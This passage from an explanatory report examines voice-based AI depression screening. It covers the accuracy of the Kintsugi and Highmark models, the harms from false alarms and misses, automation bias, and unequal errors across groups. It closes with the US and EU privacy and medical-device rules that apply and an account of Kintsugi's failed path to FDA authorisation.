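Chen and colleagues compare this with an earlier meta-analysis of doctors working without software. The doctors recognised about half of their depressed patients, and their diagnoses were right 42% of the time in a similar population. On these figures, the software would find many more depressed patients with about the same share of false alarms. This supports using it alongside a doctor. However, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same visits they reported, so a clinic should expect somewhat worse results. They also tried only one set of instructions, and Lin's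 study suggests that other wording could have flagged a very different number of patients.

### People unlike the training group

Wiley and colleagues tested Kintsugi's released model, without any adjustment, on people unlike those in its training data. On DAIC-WOZ and the extended corpus, it reached AUCs of 0.706 and 0.708, which are respectable for a model that had not trained on either. On recordings of 136 pregnant women, its AUC against the PHQ-8 was 0.510, no better than chance.

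The same recordings gave a different AUC, 0.645, when the model was tested against a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire that focuses more on feelings and less on the body. The women, recordings and model were identical, so only the change of questionnaire could explain the difference.

A likely explanation is that pregnancy itself disturbs sleep, appetite and energy, all of which the PHQ-8 measures. A pregnant woman could therefore score 10 without feeling low, and a model that responds to distress in the voice would be right not to flag her. The model's scores rose slightly with reports of crying but were almost unrelated to answers to most of the PHQ-8's questions.

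The researchers had not planned to compare the two questionnaires, and the difference between them could have been from 0.02 to 0.25. They had also changed the Edinburgh scale's answer options, so its usual cutoff may not apply. Another study would have to confirm the explanation.

The model's performance also seemed to depend on the kind of speech. Against the Edinburgh scale, its AUC was 0.653 when the women talked about their pregnancies and 0.544 when they read a set passage aloud, though the researchers did not formally test the difference.

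Training a new model on pregnant women did not solve the problem. Wiley and colleagues built one from the sound of 316 women's voices and data about their zip codes, and its AUC against the PHQ-8 was 0.494. If 12% of women were depressed, its flags would be right 12.2% of the time, so a flag would give a midwife almost no information. The small sample or the choice of measurements may explain the poor result, and a better model might still find a signal.

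An antenatal clinic would therefore need to test a voice screen on its own patients, using its existing questionnaire. The test would need more patients than the clinic might expect. With 136 women, the 95% confidence interval for the released model's AUC against the PHQ-8 ran from 0.41 to 0.61, and halving that range would take roughly four times as many women.

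## What a wrong or misused result does to a patient

A depression score can harm a patient only if it changes what someone believes or does. The same mistake can be trivial if the doctor responds by asking another question, but serious if the doctor responds by writing a prescription.

### From a false alarm to a harm

The software wrongly flags Tom, the man with a bad back, as depressed. If his doctor tells him the result, he may worry that he has an illness he hadn't noticed.

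The closest evidence on this worry comes from online questionnaires, not voice tools. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analysed a German trial of 948 adults who had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 but had no recent diagnosis or treatment. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive no result, a website message that they had significant depressive symptoms and should see a professional, or a version of that message tailored to their answers. Interviewers later reached 820 participants by phone and found that 306 (37%) did not have major depression.

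Few people became more upset about their symptoms, and the message made no clear difference. Thoughts of death or self-harm may be an exception. A month later, these had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who got the standard message, 8.1% of those who got the tailored one and 6.4% of those who got neither. The higher figure for the standard message may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and they could not explain why only that message would do harm. At six months there was no clear difference. But these people had just reported their symptoms, so the news might be more of a shock to Tom, who only came about his back.

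Tom could also get treatment he doesn't need. Of the 306 people without major depression in the German trial, about 11% later reported a diagnosis of depression or burnout, and about 21% had started psychotherapy or medication. The rates were about the same whether or not people got the message, so the screening result probably didn't lead to the diagnoses or treatment, and some of the treatment may have been for other conditions.

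That is reassuring, but the website gave its results to participants, not to their doctors. A doctor who receives a score directly may be quicker to act on it. Thombs, Markham and colleagues point out in *Screening for depression and anxiety in general practice* that the PHQ-9's instructions propose treatment based on the score alone. In the UK, half of the people who take antidepressants stay on them for more than two years, and in the US, half stay on them for more than five. Stopping can cause severe withdrawal symptoms.

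The drugs also carry a small risk of serious harm. According to the US Preventive Services Task Force's screening recommendation, *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), 0.7% of adults who took newer antidepressants in studies attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those who took a placebo. A depressed patient may reasonably accept that risk in return for relief from symptoms, but Tom is not depressed.

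The score may also stay in Tom's medical record. Years later, another doctor might see "depression" there and blame his chest pain on anxiety. Nobody knows how often this happens after screening. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (update)* found no screening trial that reported on labelling, stigma or overtreatment.

If a call centre treated a false "severe" score as an emergency, it could even send the police to Tom's home. This case is hypothetical, but easy to prevent. A depression score doesn't show that anyone is in danger, so a care manager should ask Tom about suicidal thoughts before sending help he may not want.

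### From a miss to a harm

Suppose the software gives a low depression score to Ruth, who is depressed but chats cheerfully about her garden. If her doctor ignores negative results, she is no worse off than without the software, but she is worse off if the doctor had meant to ask about her mood and decides not to because of the low score. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, in which a professional fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

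The World Health Organization study described earlier suggests that the delay may not matter much for some patients, but *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* adds that later research found a significant minority who might have benefited from treatment. Software may also miss different people than doctors do. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* reports that the Highmark model tended to underestimate the most severe cases. A patient with a true score of 22 and a predicted score of 14 would still get a flag, but might get a less urgent appointment.

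The software can also miss suicide risk. Like several other tools, the Highmark model predicts a PHQ-8 score, which doesn't cover suicidal thoughts. In the German trial, 48% of participants had thought about death or self-harm on at least several days in the previous two weeks, and a total score would not show which participants had these thoughts.

Highmark's care managers spent nearly 20% of their call time on the PHQ-9, and the paper suggests they could use that time better. But if software replaced the questionnaire, patients would no longer be asked its question about suicide unless care managers asked it separately. At the November 2025 meeting where Kintsugi spoke, an FDA official named delayed crisis detection as a risk of digital diagnostic tools (FDA, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, 2025).

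Asking about suicide is useful only if good help follows. The USPSTF reports that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the previous year, yet it found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. In a trial of 18,882 adults whose PHQ-9 answers suggested a raised risk, extra care management did not reduce suicide attempts, and a brief online skills course was associated with about 29% more attempts.

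### A correct score in the wrong hands

Now suppose the software correctly flags Karen, the chemistry teacher, and the result reaches her school's principal, who is choosing a new head of science. Karen cannot ask for a correction, because the score is right and a psychiatrist's second opinion would only confirm it.

More accurate software would make this problem worse, because the principal would have less reason to ignore a tool that is usually right. Karen's protection depends on who can see the score and how long the clinic keeps it, not on how well the software works.

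### Whether a clinician's check makes false alarms cheap

Developers and clinics can argue that false alarms matter little because a person reviews each one:

1. A flag leads only to a clinician's check, not to treatment.
2. Clinicians check every patient whom the software flags.
3. They form their own judgement instead of following the score.
4. Their judgement is good enough to clear most people who aren't depressed.
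5. The check takes little time and does the patient no harm.
6. So a false alarm costs little.

The first premise holds for a tool that prompts a clinician to ask more questions, as Kintsugi's did, but it may not hold for one that sends callers directly to different kinds of care based on their scores.

The second premise is doubtful even in a well-organised health system. The US Veterans Health Administration has required yearly depression screening for more than two decades and has mental health staff in its primary care clinics. Leung, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Population-Based Depression Detection and Management Through Universal Screening*, followed 33,694 of its patients who had newly screened positive on a two-question form. Within a year, clinicians had diagnosed 15,155 of them (45%) with depression or prescribed them an antidepressant. Many of the others were probably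 false alarms that a clinician rightly dismissed, but the records don't show whether a clinician checked the result before dismissing it or never checked it at all.

Among patients whose depression clinicians recorded, only 32% had at least three follow-up visits within 84 days, while 77% received at least minimal treatment within a year, which could mean just 60 days of antidepressants. Some patients may therefore have received pills with little follow-up, as critics of screening fear. Clinicians can neglect follow-up even when a trial calls for it. *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9* tested repeating the questionnaire with patients who already had a diagnosis, but only 40.9% of the monitored group had a follow-up score on record.

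The third premise conflicts with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, making the first ten right to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

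Clinicians' deference to computer results has also affected real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

Doctors might defer to software more when it screens for depression than when it reads a heart tracing, because they have no picture to recheck. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and showing them the software's reasons doesn't reliably help. But a doctor who doubts a depression score can ask the patient, which a radiologist looking at a mammogram usually can't do.

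Some clinicians are sceptical of AI. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read summaries of notes about an invented patient with depression. They rated the summaries lower when they believed AI had written them, whether or not the information was correct. This is evidence that psychiatrists don't simply defer to AI, but it offers Tom little protection, because a psychiatrist who marks down good and bad output alike isn't detecting the errors. The experiment also measured opinions of the summaries rather than treatment decisions.

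A trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors copied an AI system. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with notes from doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the comparison covered all visits together, so it could have missed doctors deferring to the chatbot in the few visits where it was wrong.

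The fourth premise is only partly true, because clinicians also make mistakes about depression. Thombs and colleagues cite research finding that most people who receive psychiatric prescriptions in general practice don't meet the criteria for any psychiatric disorder. A doctor who tends to overprescribe gives patients little protection from software that flags too many people.

Checking wrongly flagged patients also takes up clinicians' time. In the earlier example, the software wrongly flagged 225 of every 1,000 patients. At ten minutes each, clearing them would take 37.5 hours. Agarwal and Lang (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, argue that this time is taken from patients with known mental illness or urgent problems. Giving flagged patients a PHQ-9 first, as described earlier, would save much of it.

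The argument works for a clinic that promptly talks to everyone the software flags and treats nobody on the score alone. The clinic could also ask doctors to write down their own impression before they see the score, which should make the software less likely to sway them. Without safeguards like these, Tom's care may not match the clinic's policy that a clinician checks the result.

### What trials of depression screening show

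Even a perfect check wouldn't show that screening helps patients. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults because it sees a moderate net benefit. It reviewed 17 trials with 18,437 participants. In the eight trials that measured how many people were depressed about six months later, screening programmes lowered the odds of depression by 40%. If 30% of patients would otherwise have been depressed, the share would fall to about 20%. Average symptom scores did not clearly improve, though, and 93% of the participants were women.

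Only one of these trials was designed to measure harm. It involved 462 women who had recently given birth, and it reported no adverse events. In the other trials, the USPSTF also saw no pattern of screening making patients worse.

The critics mainly object that most of these trials tested more than screening. Only four had an unscreened control group. In the others, researchers screened everyone but gave the results only to the intervention group's clinicians. Most of the programmes also added services such as care management, so a patient who screened positive may have recovered because a nurse phoned every week, not because of the screening.

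Thombs, Ziegelstein and colleagues (2014), in *There are no randomized controlled trials*, set three conditions for a fair test of depression screening. Researchers must assign patients to groups before screening anyone, leave out people who already have a diagnosis or treatment, and offer both groups the same care for depression. None of the trials they found met all three.

In their later editorial, Thombs and Markham's team listed three large trials that the USPSTF had not reviewed. One compared screening with usual care for 1,402 British patients with osteoarthritis, and another for 1,500 American patients who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency. The third covered 10,190 members of the UK armed forces returning from deployment. None found that screening improved mental health.

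In *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, Stevermer and Cronk (2026) reply that the USPSTF left out the osteoarthritis and heart trials because their patients were not typical of primary care. They also defend the trials that gave results only to some clinicians, because those trials still test whether the information helps. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care relied on the osteoarthritis and heart trials and one trial of new mothers, and strongly recommended against routine questionnaires. It called the overall evidence very uncertain but thought false alarms would take scarce resources from people who need treatment.

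Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Stevermer was a USPSTF member when he wrote the editorial, Lang was the lead author of the Canadian guideline, and Thombs had chaired the Canadian task force but didn't vote on its depression guidance.

The evidence for screening is stronger when it is part of a programme that also organises treatment than when it is done alone. A company that sells only a voice score therefore can't claim the benefits found in trials that also provided care managers. The critics' trials don't prove that a voice score would fail, because they tested questionnaires in unusual groups of patients.

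The Highmark, Kintsugi and primary-care studies described earlier did not measure patient outcomes. None randomly assigned patients to voice screening or usual care and then checked who recovered. Such a trial should meet Thombs's three conditions and also count prescriptions, unwanted diagnoses and changes in suicidal thoughts. Until a trial does this, nobody can infer from an AUC that voice screening will make patients better off.

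### When errors fall unequally

A screen has unequal error if its sensitivity or specificity differs between groups. For example, it might miss 40% of depressed men but only 25% of depressed women. Depressed men would then be less likely than depressed women to get help, even if the screen's overall accuracy looked good.

A flag is less reliable in groups where depression is less common, even if the screen's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every group. If 12% of women and 6% of men were depressed, and a screen had 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity for both, about 29% of the women it flagged would be depressed, compared with 16% of the men. A clinic should check the rates of false positives and missed cases in each group, as well as the share of flags that are correct.

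Kintsugi's earlier model missed depression more often in men. *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis* (Mao, Wu and Chen, 2023) gives a likely reason for such results. If few of the men in the training data are depressed, a model may learn to treat a male voice as a sign of good health.

In the final test on Highmark's calls, the average error on the PHQ-8's 24-point scale was 3.95 points for women and 4.29 for men. By age, it was lowest for people 65 and over, at 3.62, and highest for those aged 40 to 64, at 4.32. The differences are small, and the lower error for older people is encouraging because their depression often goes unnoticed. But they may benefit less from a correct flag. Among the veterans with depression recorded by a clinician, the estimated chance of timely follow-up was 21% for those over 75 and 33% for those under 45.

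The differences by social disadvantage deserve more attention. Highmark grouped its members by their neighbourhood's vulnerability, based on factors such as poverty, unemployment and crowded housing.

| Neighbourhood vulnerability | Average error, tuning calls | Average error, final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3.76 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.90 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| 4 (highest) | 4.24 | 4.57 |

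The error rose with disadvantage in both sets of calls, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The paper nevertheless describes performance as maintained across subgroups, and the final test included only 51 people in the most vulnerable group. Average error also doesn't show whether the software missed depression in more of these people or wrongly flagged more of them.

In another study, Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues (2024) found that the performance of Aiberry, an app in which a bot interviews the user, did not differ by age, sex, race or ethnicity (*Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales*). They tested it on 393 adults recruited through social media, and its predictions were off by 3.3 points on average.

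A study with only a small number of people from a group could easily miss a serious bias or find one that doesn't exist. Suppose 50 of the people in a study belong to one ethnic group, 15 of them are depressed, and the software finds 11. Its measured sensitivity is 73%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 48% to 89%. To reliably detect a difference between 75% and 65% sensitivity, researchers would need more than 300 depressed people in each group. Highmark's researchers suggest a minimum of about 200 people per group, including those with and without depression, for a stable estimate of accuracy.

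These two studies also provide little evidence about language and accent. Highmark had no data on race or ethnicity and tried to exclude calls that weren't in English, while Aiberry's users had to speak English. If speech recognition mistranscribes someone with a strong accent, a model that relies on words will score things the person never said. A clinic could test for this by comparing transcripts and scores with questionnaires for patients with different accents.

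Biased software might still be fairer than current practice. The USPSTF reports that Black and Hispanic patients in US primary care are less likely than white patients to be diagnosed with depression. A screen that found 70% of depressed Black patients and 75% of depressed white patients would be unequal, but it could narrow the gap if doctors alone find a far smaller share of depressed Black patients than of depressed white patients.

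### Insurers, employers, schools, courts and police

The health insurer Highmark has already analysed its members' voices for signs of depression, in a study of its calls. It had a financial interest in the results. According to the paper, people with both a mental health condition and a chronic physical illness cost about three times as much to care for as people with the physical illness alone. Bradley Karlin, the study's first author, later told the FDA's advisory committee that changes in the severity of depression go along with changes in the total cost of care.

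That interest could benefit members, because an insurer that finds and treats depression early may save money. But an insurer could instead use the scores to avoid expensive customers. The Highmark study doesn't describe any use of scores to set prices or refuse cover. A life or disability insurer would have a more obvious motive to use them this way, and it already records phone calls.

The clearest documented cases of mental health screening by employers come from the armed forces, though they use questionnaires rather than voice software. The US post-deployment form described earlier shows how such screening can discourage the honesty it depends on, because service members fear that their answers will harm their careers. An employer that used software to score job interviews or sales calls would not need honest answers about mental health, but the people it scored would have no chance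 to explain a low mood or a bad night's sleep. Some laws restrict such uses at work.

Schools have gone further in using speech, through Clarigent's counselling app and the AdoDAS recordings described earlier. Governments are also paying for questionnaires. Australia has put more than 10 million Australian dollars into a mental health screening tool for schools, according to *Potential mental health-related harms associated with the universal screening*. Yet *Screening for depression in children and adolescents in primary care* found no studies of whether screening young people in healthcare settings does more good than harm. A false alarm at school could also reach teachers and classmates, who have no duty to check whether it is correct.

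Courts have dealt with therapy records, as in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, though not with voice scores. Proof News has reported on a woman whose Talkspace sessions came out in court. Lawyers could ask for depression scores next. In a custody dispute, Karen's husband might run Kintsugi's released model on her old voicemails and offer the result as evidence. The score would not measure how good a parent she was, and the model's developers never tested it on angry messages to a spouse.

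Police could make the same mistake with a recorded interview or emergency call. A frightened person may speak slowly, pause often and sound flat without being depressed. An officer who takes a high depression score as a sign of instability might treat a witness as unreliable or a caller as dangerous before any clinician has spoken to them.

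## Which rules apply to the recordings and to the screening tools

Karen's rights would depend on whether the same program scored her voice for depression at her clinic, on her health insurer's call line, in an app she downloaded or in a job interview with a private company, even if she got the same score each time. In the United States, privacy law depends mostly on who holds the information, and device law on what the software's maker intends it to do. European rules depend more on the kind of information and the setting.

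### What HIPAA lets a clinic or insurer do

HIPAA covers Karen's health insurer and almost certainly her clinic. It doesn't cover a job interview, and it covers the app only if a clinic or insurer provides it.

Even where HIPAA applies, a clinic or insurer can score Karen without asking her. The law lets them use patients' information without permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include care management and quality assessment. The clinic could count the score as treatment, and the insurer could count it as care management.

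HIPAA limits what the clinic and the software company can do with the recording and the score. The clinic needs a contract with the company, which generally can't train its own products on identifiable recordings unless patients authorise it. But the contract may let the company de-identify the recordings before training on them, and HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified recordings. In most cases the clinic would need Karen's written authorisation to give her score to an employer.

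Karen's health insurer would struggle to use the score to raise her premium. HIPAA lets insurers use most health information other than genetic data to set prices, but the Affordable Care Act stops them from charging individuals and small groups more because of poor health. Neither law would help her if she applied for life insurance, because a life insurer is not a health plan.

### Whether a session recording can be a psychotherapy note

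HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes. These are notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse the conversation in a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. A clinic needs the patient's written authorisation for most uses of these notes. Without authorisation, the therapist who wrote them can still use them for treatment, and the clinic can use them to train its own students and trainees.

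The definition leaves out prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, clinical test results, and summaries of the patient's diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress. These get only HIPAA's ordinary protection.

A recording might qualify as a psychotherapy note, because the definition covers notes "recorded (in any medium)". Suppose Karen's therapist records a session, keeps the file on an encrypted drive away from her chart, and replays it only to prepare for the next session. The recording serves the same purpose as written notes. But it contains the conversation itself rather than the therapist's account of it, and it may include material the definition excludes, such as a discussion of Karen's medication. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether such a recording qualifies. A careful clinic would restrict access to it as if it were a psychotherapy note, but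 wouldn't assume that a court would treat it as one.

An ambient scribe's recording is less likely to qualify for the extra protection, because the scribe makes it to write notes for the chart. The Highmark calls are less likely still, because most of them were probably care management rather than counselling. A depression score almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it resembles a test result or a summary of symptoms. The extra protection could therefore cover everything Karen said about losing the twins but not the score that software derived from it.

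Classing recordings as psychotherapy notes can also limit patients' access to them. HIPAA gives people a right to see their medical records but not psychotherapy notes about them, so a clinic that classed its recordings this way could refuse Karen a copy.

### Federal Trade Commission cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, regulates some app practices that HIPAA doesn't cover. It can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly, whether or not HIPAA applies.

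In 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising privacy and then giving customers' email addresses, IP addresses and answers from intake questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. The FTC also objected to a seal on BetterHelp's website that implied the company complied with HIPAA. Without admitting wrongdoing, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising. An email address on BetterHelp's list suggested that its owner had sought therapy, even if advertisers knew nothing of what the person had told a therapist.

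The FTC brought a similar case in 2024 against Cerebral, which offers mental health treatment online. The agency alleged that tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had passed information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral had also mailed promotional postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, and the wording appeared to reveal their diagnoses. The company agreed to pay more than $7 million and accepted a ban on using health information for most advertising.

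Both cases relied heavily on broken promises. If Karen's app clearly stated that it would sell her depression score, the FTC would find it harder to prove deception but could still argue that the sale was unfair. A separate FTC rule on health breaches requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when the app discloses their health information without permission, as well as when a hacker steals it.

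The FTC can also make a company destroy models that it trained on improperly collected data. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to do this after its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent. Such an order could work against a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it would do little about a model like Kintsugi's, which strangers have already copied.

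### State laws on voices and health data

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. The law exempts information captured from a patient in a healthcare setting, so it matters more for the app and the employer than for the clinic.

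A vendor could argue that its software measures mood and never identifies anyone. A plaintiff could cite the experiment described earlier, in which a depression model had also learned to tell speakers apart. Courts would probably ask whether the company's data could identify the speaker, and a company that kept only the final score would have a stronger defense than one that kept voiceprints. The law would offer workers limited protection, because it lets employers make signing the release a condition of employment.

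Washington's My Health My Data Act fits a depression score more closely. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what the customer's request requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Customers can demand deletion and can sue. But the Act doesn't cover data that HIPAA protects, or people acting as employees.

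In California, where Karen lives, the medical confidentiality law treats companies that offer mental health apps as healthcare providers if they market the apps as mental health services and use people's information to provide those services. A company that marketed its app as a diary with a "mood forecast" might avoid this rule, even if the app ran the same model.

### Scoring a job applicant

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with 15 or more workers from giving applicants a medical examination before offering them a job. Once someone works there, an examination has to relate to the job and be necessary for the business.

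Software that screens applicants for depression would very likely count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company gave employees seeking promotion a psychological test that it said measured personality traits. The test could also reveal mental illness, and a federal appeals court ruled that it was a medical examination. An employer that relabelled Karen's depression score "resilience" could face the same ruling.

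Karen would know she was being screened for depression if an interviewer handed her a PHQ-9, but she could easily fail to notice software that scored a recorded interview.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all four uses in the European Union. It bans processing health data unless an exception applies. A clinic can rely on an exception for care by professionals who have a duty of secrecy, so it may not need Karen's consent under the GDPR. It still has to tell her what it does with her data. The app would normally need her explicit consent. An insurer would need explicit consent or a basis in national law. An employer would find it hard to rely on consent, because an applicant who wants the job isn't free to refuse.

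Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice largely settle whether a wrong depression score is health data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it ruled that orders from an online pharmacy were health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

Biometric data gets the same special protection only when it is processed to identify someone, as when a bank checks Karen's voice against a stored voiceprint. A program that only estimates her mood does not meet that condition, but its output is health data, so the practical difference is small.

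A Hungarian case shows how the GDPR can apply to a call line. Budapest Bank ran software on recorded customer-service calls to detect callers' emotions and decide whom to ring back. The bank had told customers about the recordings but had not properly informed them about the emotion analysis. In 2022, the national data protection authority announced a fine of 250 million forints. Highmark's notice to its callers was similarly general, although no European law applied to it.

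The rules also require companies to keep health data secure. Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo 608,000 euros in 2021 for poor security and for reporting the breach late.

The current test for pseudonymised data comes from *EDPS v SRB*, a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025. An EU banking agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has means it could reasonably use to identify the people. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected their data. It could, so it should have told them that Deloitte might receive their comments.

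Suppose Anna's clinic sends her coded transcripts to a software company. The clinic still holds personal data, because it has the key to the code, and it must tell Anna about the company. The data the company holds might be anonymous, unless her place on the town's fire crew identifies her. Anonymity would be even harder to claim if the clinic also sent the audio.

### When the software is a medical device

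Device law, not privacy law, governs whether a depression score must be accurate enough for medical use. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

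Some software meets the definition of a medical device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. One example is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition who feel anxious.

A disclaimer doesn't necessarily take a product outside the rules. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and distribution, as well as from the company's statements. A program that suggests a walk when Karen sounds tired could be a wellness product, but one that predicts her PHQ-9 score would be hard to describe as unrelated to disease, even with "not for diagnosis" at the bottom of the screen.

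The category also covers more than diagnosis. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a set of slides from the agency's team for neurodiagnostic devices, includes in it anything intended to contribute to a patient's assessment, evaluation or monitoring. A tool that only prompts a clinician to ask more questions therefore falls within the category.

The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support (software that helps clinicians make decisions) on January 6, 2026 (Nixon Peabody, *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework*, 2026). The agency presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Danzis and Dworkin's *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (2026) calls them more measured than some people had expected.

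Some decision-support software is exempt from device rules, but only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that scores depression from a patient's voice would probably not qualify, because a doctor can't check how a neural network interpreted a pause. With a PHQ-9, the doctor can read the patient's answers and disagree with the total.

Medical device law mostly governs companies that make and sell products. If a vendor sells software to detect depression in job applicants, the software is a medical device no matter who buys it. An employer that downloads Kintsugi's released model and runs it privately isn't selling anything, so the FDA would be unlikely to help Karen.

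### The De Novo route

A new device can reach the US market in three main ways. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show independently that the device is safe and effective. Low- and moderate-risk devices can use the 510(k) route if the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, or the De Novo route if no such device exists.

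A voice-based screening tool would have few precedents at the FDA. Gupta lists QbCheck, which measures attention and movement in people being assessed for ADHD, and two aids for diagnosing autism in children. One autism aid analyses answers about behaviour and a scored video, and the other tracks the child's gaze. According to the executive summary, the agency has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. At the committee meeting, the head of the FDA's device centre said more narrowly that none uses generative AI for mental health.

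A successful De Novo request creates a new category of device, and later companies can use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with the first device. The first company therefore pays to answer questions that its competitors can partly avoid.

Those questions vary with the tool's purpose. Under Gupta's scheme, a tool that measures severity has to be accurate and give stable results when someone repeats the test. A monitoring tool has to detect changes that matter clinically. For an aid to diagnosis, the company needs to show how a clinician would combine the result with other information. The company also has to define "clinical truth", the standard it uses to count the software's mistakes. Depression has no blood test that could serve as this standard, so the problem of flawed labels arises here too.

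### What the FDA's advisers said about diagnosis

The committee that heard from Kintsugi in November 2025 did not vote on voice screening or discuss it as a separate question. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the agency asked members about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression. It then asked them to suppose that the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, and finally let it diagnose and treat several conditions linked to sadness.

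Members saw much more risk when the software made the diagnosis. According to the FDA's minutes, they thought that a safe diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and that current AI could not do these things reliably. They wanted evidence that the product's diagnoses closely matched clinicians', extensive data from randomised trials, and a way for the software to stop or call in a person when its result was uncertain. They considered diagnosing several conditions at once the riskiest proposal.

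These views are arguments against an app that diagnoses Karen by itself. They apply less to a tool that prompts her doctor, because the doctor can rule out other explanations, unless automation bias prevents it. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that tools for clinicians, such as AI scribes, might evolve towards diagnosis. A vendor would be moving in that direction if it added a depression score to a scribe.

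Public speakers disagreed about how strict the FDA should be. Diana Zuckerman, head of a health research centre, argued that the line between wellness and medical products is flawed because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash and so has an interest in avoiding stricter rules, replied in effect that existing rules already deal with the main risks of such products. According to the FDA's web page for the meeting, *November 6, 2025* (2025), the committee's advice does not bind the agency, though it generally follows its committees' recommendations.

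### How far Kintsugi got

Kintsugi shut down in February 2026 without FDA authorisation, and accounts differ on whether it ever applied. Hart's report that the company failed to secure clearance in time could suggest a refusal. Nico's *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance. But the regulatory consultancy Innolitics states in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi never got to file its De Novo request.

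The first-hand records support Innolitics's account. Kintsugi's slides list four one-hour pre-submission meetings with the FDA, one a year from 2022 to 2025. In these meetings, a company asks for advice before it applies. The first dealt with the De Novo route and the standard for counting errors. Later ones covered the design of the main trial, the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and finally whether the tool was useful in practice and whether people could use it properly.

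According to the FDA's transcript, Grace Chang told the committee on November 6, 2025 that the main study "is being submitted". The minutes call the De Novo submission "upcoming". One of her slides describes the study as "in its FDA De Novo submission", which may explain why some people thought the company had already applied.

Kintsugi could hardly have filed that day anyway. Because the federal government was partly shut down, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, as *US federal shutdown bites FDA* (McCarty, 2025) had reported in October. De Novo requests require a fee. The shutdown ended on November 12, which left about three months before the company closed.

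Chang's closing letter says only that the company "may not have reached the finish line" and doesn't mention a filing or a refusal. Hart reports that the company ran out of money "waiting for its final submission". The FDA doesn't publish pending or declined De Novo requests, so outsiders can't completely rule out a late filing. But the evidence suggests that the company ran out of money before it applied, and none of it indicates that the FDA turned the software down.

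According to Nico, Chang said the company had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. That is more than half of the company's total funding, which Nico puts at $28 million. Chang told the committee that each round of advice could take 100 days or more, a long wait for a start-up that is paying engineers.

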